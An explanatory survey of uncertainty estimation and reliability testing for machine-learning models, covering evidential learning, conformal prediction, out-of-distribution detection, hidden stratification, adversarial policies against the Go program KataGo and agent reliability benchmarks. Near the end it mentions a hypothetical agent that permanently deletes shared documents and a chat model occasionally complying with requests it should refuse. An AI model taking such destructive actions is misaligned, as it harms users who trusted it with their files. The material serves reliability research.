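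warning = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This distance measures deviations relative to their usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the class mean by 10 on the widely spread feature gets a warning score of 1, while one that differs by only 5 on the narrowly spread feature gets a score of 25.

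The method needs no retraining, only one pass over the training data and a small calculation for each new input. It assumes that the features of each class form a normally distributed cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would lead to exactly the softmax formula. But a softmax classifier can also separate clouds of other shapes, so they say only that the features "might" be distributed this way. They also refine the method, for example by combining distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation examples.

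An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. The warning signal is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Lolla and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which also trains the compressed numbers to follow a simple distribution. They expect a high error on inputs that are unfamiliar, underrepresented or hard to learn. Engineers have to train an additional half-network, the decoder, to rebuild the input, and run it on each input. The method relies on familiar inputs being easier to rebuild, but some inputs are easy to rebuild because they contain little detail. A blank grey image might get a low error even if the training set contained nothing like it.

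Both signals measure how unfamiliar an input is, rather than whether the prediction is wrong. Feature distance works only if the features capture what is unusual about the input. For example, features that separate cats from dogs might not distinguish an airplane from either.

### Evidence as an output

Evidential learning tries to get a measure of epistemic uncertainty from a single run of a single network. In the version by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the network replaces the softmax with a function whose outputs can't be negative. It treats each output eᵢ as an amount of evidence for class i, as if it had counted that many supporting examples. With K classes,

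S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1), pᵢ = (eᵢ + 1)/S, u = K/S

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i and u is the uncertainty. Suppose there are ten classes and the network outputs 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others. S is then 50, the probability of the first class is 0.82 and u is 0.2. With no evidence at all, every class has a probability of 0.1 and u is 1.

Unlike softmax probabilities, these numbers can distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. With three classes and no evidence, each probability is one third and the uncertainty u is 1. With seven units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still one third, but u falls to 0.125. Training penalises wrong probabilities, and an additional penalty pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero.

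Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, adapted the idea to quantities. Two of the paper's authors, Amini and Rus, later co-wrote the Capsa paper. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, from which it calculates

prediction = γ, aleatoric = β/(α − 1), epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1))

The output ν can be read as a number of observations. If α = 3, β = 4 and ν = 8, the aleatoric variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 2/8, or 0.25. Training adds a penalty of |y − γ|(2ν + α), so the penalty for a given error grows with the amount of evidence the network predicts. On a benchmark of Boston house prices, one prediction took 0.85 milliseconds, compared with 3.24 for dropout and 3.35 for an ensemble, each with five samples run in parallel.

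The main objection is that training data contain correct answers but no correct amounts of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the penalties researchers had proposed do not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they extended the result and concluded that no penalty seems to reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way the usual penalties reward faithful probabilities.

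*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under several widely used evidential penalties, the ideal network reports a total of 1/λ units of evidence on every input from the training distribution. Here λ is a weight, set by engineers, that controls how strongly training discourages evidence. The network divides the total among the classes according to their true probabilities. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the total is 100 units and u is 10/(100 + 10), or about 0.09. This value is the same after a thousand training examples as after a billion, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. As λ approaches zero, the evidence grows without limit.

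Other critics have found problems in training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network learns nothing from examples to which it assigns zero evidence, although it most needs to learn from these. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and colleagues, 2022) attributes the method's apparent success to the way its uncertainties converge during training. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evidential network can become more uncertain as it gets more data.

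Evidential warnings may still be useful despite these problems. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it is not, but points out that the tasks on which these methods have done well need only a relative measure of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs despite measuring uncertainty poorly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, accepts the criticism and treats the method as a useful heuristic. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody reads u = 0.2 as a 20% chance of error.

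### Capsa's wrapper

Capsa is a way of adding such signals to existing networks rather than a new signal. Lolla and colleagues describe it as a transformation Φ that turns a model f into a new model g:

g = Φ(f), and g(x) returns ŷ and R

Here ŷ is the usual prediction and R is a list of the risk measures the user has chosen. For each measure, a software wrapper transforms the network in four steps. It first takes a feature extractor from the original network, by default everything except the last layer. It then modifies the layers where the measure requires it, for example by inserting dropout. Next it adds any new parts, such as an output for σ, a decoder or extra copies of the model. Finally, it changes the training penalty. The paper implements wrappers for predicted variance, dropout, ensembles and reconstruction error, and one that estimates how common an input's combination of features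 was in the training data.

Several wrappers can share one feature extractor. During training, Capsa adds together the adjustments that each measure's penalty makes to the shared weights. It can nest one method inside another, for example by building an ensemble whose members each predict a variance. To combine dropout with an autoencoder, it either takes a weighted sum of their uncertainties or runs the autoencoder several times with dropout on. Sharing saves computation. On one regression dataset, training an autoencoder with dropout took 457 seconds, compared with 440 for an autoencoder alone, 311 for dropout alone and 857 for an ensemble.

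Most of these measures require new training, so the change to the model is larger than the word "wrapper" suggests. An engineer with only a finished model and no training data could not use them as the paper describes. Lolla and colleagues also argue that combining measures improves the estimates through redundancy. Redundancy helps most when the signals fail on different inputs, but signals that share features may fail together. For example, if the shared layers discard the detail that distinguishes a dog on a sofa from a cat on a sofa, a variance output attached to those layers can't recover it.

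### From a number to a decision

A warning has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a system should refer the case to a person when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a referral

Suppose an error has a loss of 100 and a referral has a loss of 1. At 98% confidence, a model should still refer the case, because acting on its answer has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2. It should act alone only when its confidence is at least 99%. It would then refer photograph B, where the ensemble's confidence was 97.2%, along with every correct answer below 99%. If an error had a loss of only 20, the threshold would be 95% and the model would act on its wrong answer to photograph B.

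This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 0.5% of such cases wrong, a referral costs 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 1.5, which is still less than the cost of 2 for keeping the model's answer. At a 2% error rate, a referral costs 3, so the system should keep the model's answer.

When some errors are worse than others, a single penalty for every error is not enough. Sensoy and colleagues use their table of harms to choose the answer itself. Suppose a scan has a 3% chance of showing a malignant tumour, and that missing a malignant tumour counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. The expected harm is 3 for answering "benign" and 0.97 for answering "malignant", so "malignant" is the better answer even though it is 97% likely to be wrong. In their classifier, the harms influence the starting evidence for each class, so they affect the answer mainly when the network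 itself has found little evidence.

These rules need probabilities that match real frequencies. If answers given at 98% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from acting is 10 rather than 2. A Mahalanobis distance of 25 or a mutual information of 0.629 isn't a probability. To use such a score, engineers can run the model on labelled examples it did not train on and find the score at which the error rate passes 1%. Conformal prediction chooses thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. Both approaches depend on later inputs resembling the labelled examples. A hospital that can review only 50 scans in every 1,000 could skip setting a threshold and review the 50 with the highest scores, since only the ranking would matter.

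In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue that the best way to rank inputs by uncertainty depends on the purpose. They compared uncertainty measures on abstention, detecting unfamiliar inputs and active learning, in which a model picks the unlabelled examples for people to label next.

For abstention, they proved that a system should withhold the answers with the highest expected loss, whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. If all errors are equally bad, the right score is one minus the largest averaged probability, which is 0.60 for photograph A. Mutual information can be a poor substitute. If every member of an ensemble gives an ambiguous garment a 50% chance of being a shirt and 50% of being a T-shirt, the mutual information is zero, but half of such answers will be wrong. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate,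 so it would not help with photograph B.

Mutual information did best at detecting unfamiliar inputs in a test by Hofman and colleagues. They trained an ensemble on small photographs in ten classes and tested whether it could pick out photographs from a collection with 100 other classes. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. They warn that the result may depend on which unfamiliar inputs the test uses.

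In active learning the order was reversed, and the measure of disagreement about the most likely class did best on the image collections reported. It averages how much more probability each member gives to its own top class than to the ensemble's top class. Photograph A scores 0.48, so an active learning system would select it for a person to label. Photograph B scores zero because all five members ranked "cat" first, so the system would not select it, even though its label could correct them.

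## What can be proved about warning signals

Conformal prediction provides the strongest guarantee for a warning signal. It outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and engineers choose in advance how often the set must contain the right answer. A large set serves as the warning. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method over decades (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

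### A guarantee from ranks

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the version most common in practice, split conformal prediction. It needs a finished model and a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples that the model did not train on. Engineers pick a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of class y. They then take three steps:

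1. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error rate they are willing to accept.
3. For each new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If that score is 0.75, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.25. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the set contains only "chicken". For photograph A, where the five ensemble members disagreed and their average probabilities were 0.40 for cat, 0.23 for chicken and 0.37 for dog, the set contains "cat" and "dog". A system could act on the first photograph and refer the second to a person.

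The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal prediction guarantee holds for any model, any distribution of data and any number of calibration examples, n, but a poor model will produce large prediction sets. With a 10% target error rate and fewer than nine calibration examples, the required position in the sorted list of calibration scores is higher than n, so the set has to include every possible answer.

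The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the examples are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked together with the 999 calibration scores. The set contains the correct answer if this score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 900th-lowest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score's rank is 900 or lower, so the chance is exactly 900 in 1,000. Ties can only raise this chance.

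Training examples can't replace the calibration set. The network has already fitted them, so their scores tend to be too low, and a new example's score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank among them.

The method also works for numerical predictions. If the network predicts a distance and a standard deviation σ, the score can be the size of the error divided by σ. With a threshold of 1.8 and a σ of 2 metres, the output is the predicted distance plus or minus 3.6 metres. This corrects for a σ that is generally too small, and the errors don't have to follow a normal distribution.

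### What the average can hide

The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. Overall coverage can be 90% even if the sets never contain the right answer for the hardest 5% of inputs, provided they contain it for 94.7% of the rest (0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90). Photograph B, which the ensemble confidently mislabelled, could be one of the hard inputs. Its set would then contain only "cat" and give no warning.

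Average coverage can also understate the error rate of a system that acts alone whenever the set has a single answer. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sets have one answer and 200 have two. At 90% coverage, 100 sets miss the right answer. If all of the two-answer sets contain it, the 100 misses fall among the 800 single-answer sets, and the system is wrong in 12.5% of the cases where it acts alone.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under the age of 25. Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them:

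P(the set contains the correct answer | input = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. If the measurements are continuous, almost certainly no earlier patient had exactly the same measurements as a new one. Without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, the data can't rule out that the response jumps to an extreme value for exactly those measurements. A method that allows for every such jump must produce intervals of infinite average length.

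Barber and colleagues therefore looked at a weaker goal, a guarantee for every group above a certain size. Suppose engineers want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5/5, or 10%. With 999 calibration examples, the threshold would be the 995th smallest score instead of the 900th, so the sets could be much larger. The paper's main theorem is that, without assumptions about the data, this kind of solution gives essentially the shortest intervals possible on average.

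Engineers can get guarantees for a limited collection of groups that they choose in advance, for example by computing a separate threshold for each age band or class. Each group needs enough calibration examples of its own, which may be hard to find for a rare disease. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other attempts to get closer to coverage for each input, which relax the goal or add assumptions about the data. None of these methods lets engineers set a threshold for the hardest 5% of inputs, because they would first need a way to recognise those inputs, which is what they wanted the warning signal for.

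### When the inputs change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose 90% of a car's calibration images show clear weather and 10% show fog. The prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of clear images and 45% of foggy ones, which averages to 90%. If the car moves to a place where half the images are foggy, coverage falls to 70%, even though the network and threshold are the same.

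Engineers can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by how common its kind of input is in use, divided by how common it was in calibration. If foggy images make up 50% of inputs in use but only 10% of the calibration set, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each clear one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. In a calibration set of 999 images, the 100 or so foggy ones would account for about half the total weight.

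Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting works under three conditions. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must stay the same, the engineers must know the weights (at least up to a constant factor), and every kind of input that occurs in use must have been possible in calibration. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier violates the third condition, because no weighting of cats and dogs can make up for the absence of airplanes. A similar method handles a change in how common each class is, as when a disease breaks out, provided that each class still looks the same. For more general shifts, the weights depend on how inputs and answers have changed together, which engineers can rarely estimate.

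When engineers don't know how the inputs have changed, they can fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of example i and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data changes when example i and the new input trade places. Suppose old examples carry half the weight and have a d of 0.2, while recent ones have a d of zero. A 90% target then guarantees only 80%. Halving the weight of the old examples raises this to 85%. The formula is useful for deciding what to weight heavily, but engineers can't calculate the guaranteed figure without knowing the distances, and these depend on the shift they were unsure about.

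### Detecting inputs from an unknown source

The argument from ranks also yields an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Each input's score is the distance of its features from the training data, and the alarm goes off when at most nine of 999 calibration inputs have a score at least as high. A new input from the same source as the calibration inputs has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest of the 1,000, so the alarm falsely flags at most 1% of familiar inputs. The argument doesn't establish how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm catches, because that depends on whether their scores are higher, and the calibration set contains none of them.

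In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest that any classifier of the available kind could achieve. The gap between the two must shrink at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. They prove that if every combination is allowed, detection isn't learnable for any kind of classifier that can both accept and reject inputs.

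One reason a classifier may be unable to learn the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs is that some of them look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and the unfamiliar inputs are photographs of foxes. Suppose also that 20% of the familiar photographs and 50% of the fox photographs are too blurry to tell apart. If foxes make up 10% of 1,000 inputs, there are 180 blurry familiar photographs and 50 blurry fox photographs, so the classifier should accept blurry photographs. If foxes make up half, there are 100 and 250, so it should reject them. The training data contain no foxes and are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is better. Any rule it learns will be worse than the best one in at least one of the cases, however many cat and dog photographs it is trained on.

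*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though a ranking doesn't require a rule for accepting or rejecting and its AUROC doesn't depend on how common foxes are. Suppose foxes resemble some of the cats and wolves resemble some of the dogs. The best ranking for detecting foxes gives fox-like cats a higher warning than wolf-like dogs, and the best ranking for detecting wolves does the reverse. Training data with only cats and dogs doesn't determine which ranking the algorithm will need.

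Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. For classifiers built from fully connected networks, the researchers prove that it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has about 7,400 digits. They also prove that, with a single familiar class, detection without overlap is learnable only if the available classifiers include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

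The results are more favourable when the range of possibilities is narrower. With a finite number of familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single classifier can be close to the best on the familiar inputs and on all the unfamiliar sources at once. Fang and colleagues expect detection to work for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data. They conclude that one algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. A detector could still work well for a particular camera and a known set of hazards. The theorems also assume that the algorithm trains only on familiar examples, so they don't apply directly to methods that add unfamiliar ones, though the added examples can't cover every possible source either.

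### What disagreement leaves out

*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that the number of members in an ensemble limits how much disagreement it can express. For M equally weighted members, mutual information can't exceed ln M. With five members, the average probability of a class is at least one fifth of the probability any single member gives it. The logarithm of a member's probability is therefore at most ln 5 above the logarithm of the average. Mutual information is an average of these differences, so it is at most ln 5, or about 1.61.

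An ensemble's score reaches the cap when its five members are each certain of a different class. A slightly odd photograph and complete nonsense would get this same score if both split the members this way. Doubling the number of members raises the cap by only 0.69. The score also cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of classes. For the three classes of photograph A, that limit is 1.10.

The cap probably matters less in practice than it might seem, because an alarm set at 0.5 can work well on a scale that ends at 1.61. The paper also warns of cases like photograph B, where disagreement is far below any cap.

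The researchers also tested an ensemble of five small networks on a mixture of 80% familiar photographs and 20% house numbers. Total entropy tended to be higher for the house numbers, but disagreement did not. Discarding the inputs with the most disagreement also improved accuracy less than discarding those with the lowest top probability. The networks were weak, with about 68% accuracy on the familiar photographs, and Hofman and colleagues got much better results from mutual information in their own test. The experiment therefore shows only that disagreement can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs.

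Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make a more general criticism in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. A model's expected error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the aleatoric part of the error. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all the networks training might have produced, and variance is how much those predictions differ. Bias and variance both come from what the model has not learned, so both should count as epistemic, but disagreement among networks can reveal only variance.

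Suppose the true noise in a distance measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and every member of an ensemble overestimates the distance by 2 metres. The members agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the same error occurs throughout the training data, each member learns a variance of about 2² + 0.1², or 4.01, and treats nearly all of it as noise. The researchers saw this pattern in an artificial dataset where one region had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. The ensemble missed the curve, overestimated the noise there and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

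In such a case the total uncertainty is still high, so an alarm based on the total could still work. But an engineer who read the split literally would misdiagnose the problem, concluding that more data couldn't help when in fact the networks hadn't learned the curve. Even the total may be too low on unfamiliar inputs, because the predicted variance doesn't necessarily rise there.

Ensembles also miss part of the variance because their members usually train on the same examples, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change with a different training set. To measure this missing variance, researchers generated 20 artificial datasets and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than across an ordinary ensemble of 10. The other methods the researchers tested, including ensembles whose members train on different resamples of the data, also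 gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, so a low value is weak evidence of safety, though a high one is still a reason for caution.

### Rare failures and false alarms

In the earlier example of a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.7%, fewer than one alarm in seven marked an error. The proportion can be far lower when failures are rarer, even with a much better detector. Suppose a system fails on 100 of every million inputs, and a detector catches 99% of the failures while falsely flagging 1% of the correct outputs. For every million inputs, the detector would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 would mark a failure.

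| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 102. As a simple on-off alarm, the detector has an AUROC of 0.99, but false alarms still outnumber real ones because there are almost 10,000 correct outputs for every failure. A camera network that processes 30 images a second gets through a million in just over nine hours, so this detector would raise about 18 false alarms a minute.

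Whether that is acceptable depends on how much loss an error causes relative to a referral. If the ratio is 100, as in the earlier example, the detector prevents 9,900 units of loss but its referrals add 10,098, so using it slightly increases the total loss. If the ratio is 1,000, the detector is well worth using, provided that reviewers still take the alarms seriously when about 99 in 100 are false.

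For half of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 99% of failures could flag only about one correct output in 10,000. Engineers would need at least 9,999 calibration examples to guarantee that false alarm rate using the argument from ranks. Measuring how many failures the detector catches is harder, because a million labelled inputs would contain only about 100 failures.

A second detector could help by checking every alarm from the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the two detectors share features, the second would probably remove far fewer false alarms.

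## What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every test input equally and every error equally. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in which groups of inputs they get wrong, how much harm their errors cause, how consistently they succeed when a task is repeated, and how well they perform under new conditions. The most serious failures may also be so rare that the test contains none of them.

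### Failures too rare for the test set

Suppose a system makes no errors on 10,000 test inputs. A system that fails on 0.03% of inputs would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so testers who accept a 5% risk of being wrong can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 300 failures a day.

The limit is the failure rate p at which

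(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of tests. For large n, p is close to 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without an error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the target of the US aviation regulator, which is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To confirm this by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophic error.

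AI systems can have far more users than test inputs. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

Failures reported after release could help, but only if someone also records how much people used the system. Ten failures in a thousand uses call for a different response than ten in a billion. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident records rarely include usage, so readers usually can't turn the counts into failure rates.

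### Weak groups inside a good average

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that a model can have good average accuracy but perform poorly on the patients who matter most. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a dataset contains distinct, unlabelled subgroups.

One network detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked X-rays with a pneumothorax above those without, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. The network had presumably learned to detect the drain, which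 is useless for finding untreated patients.

A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but about 90% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the average. Even if the network had missed all 38, it would still have found about 93% of the fractures.

The researchers tried three ways of finding weak subgroups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images to match, but they may leave some out. A person can look for a pattern in the errors, as the radiologist did, though rare subgroups are easy to overlook. An algorithm can also group images with similar features and compare the groups' error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On bone X-rays, the same algorithm failed to separate out the images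 with implanted hardware, which the network classified more accurately than the others.

Researchers have since developed training methods that minimise the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume that engineers can identify the groups, and proposes a way to look for groups when patient records are incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that some failures come from properties of the image signal that hospitals don't record. Alarms based on feature distance can also miss these failures, because the differences are subtle. Grouping images by their features can miss them as well, because training encourages a network to ignore details that don't help to predict the label, so its features may lack the property the failures share.

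### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Testing can also fail to distinguish a good network from a bad one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. These networks may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

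They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference but not β or D individually. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. Yet infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 1.5% in the second. A forecaster who checked the model only against early data would have no reason to prefer either pair of values.

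The researchers looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training a standard 50-layer network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Networks that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones. A larger network trained on much more data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its accuracy there still varied about eight times as much as on ordinary ones.

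Networks trained by the same procedure also made different errors. Pairs of the 50-layer networks disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Developers can use this disagreement as a warning signal if they train an ensemble, but not if they train only one network. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed is a conservative test, because it doesn't explore every network that the procedure could produce.

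The problem also appeared in a medical system designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two were almost equally well calibrated on four camera types from the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that the training data did not include. A clinic with that camera could have received either version.

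Underspecification is different from the chest-drain problem. Drains helped predict the label in the X-ray collection, so most networks trained on it would probably learn to use them. When training is underspecified, one of the candidate networks may work well in new conditions, but ordinary test accuracy can't identify it.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check how a network behaves under chosen conditions. Testers may not think of the right conditions, so Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, trained a second network to search for them. For image classifiers, it tries 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, and is rewarded most when the classifier is confidently wrong. The search can find failures that a random sample would miss, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in use. As Sagar and colleagues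 point out, a car's failures in snow may not matter in a tropical city, so a person still has to judge which failures are important.

### A weakness that opponents can exploit

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for failures in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

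The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo learned from games against itself to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and it searches for moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Since it kept choosing moves that led to the capture, it must have rated losing positions as winning ones. An alarm based on its estimate would therefore have given no useful warning.

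Human experts can copy the strategy. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post by a Go player, describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak human could easily win, and questions whether such a program should be called superhuman. The term fits KataGo's average results but not its worst games.

Later attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. They then trained an older version through nine rounds against successively newer attackers. It learned to beat each one it had met, but another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's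 computation, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. A program that used a transformer, a different type of network, also lost to ring attacks.

The attack is weak evidence of how KataGo performs against ordinary opponents, who seldom create such positions. It matters for systems that someone has a reason to attack, because an attacker can trigger a rare failure as often as they like.

### The reliability of AI agents

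An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking many steps, such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had become more reliable as well as more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

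Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The study used twelve metrics:

| Aspect | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
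| Robustness | Accuracy retained after tool faults, after changes of format and after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, measured by AUROC; the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

A task's score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. With five runs, the score is 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while another solves every task in three runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. A user could give the first agent only the tasks it can do. If the second agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, it has only an 8% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

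Accuracy treats all errors alike, whereas the safety metrics account for their severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. The researchers use a language model to classify violations by severity, then weight them 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the combined safety score, they multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from one. An agent with mild violations on 4% of tasks and one with severe violations on 1% both score 0.99, so the researchers also report frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

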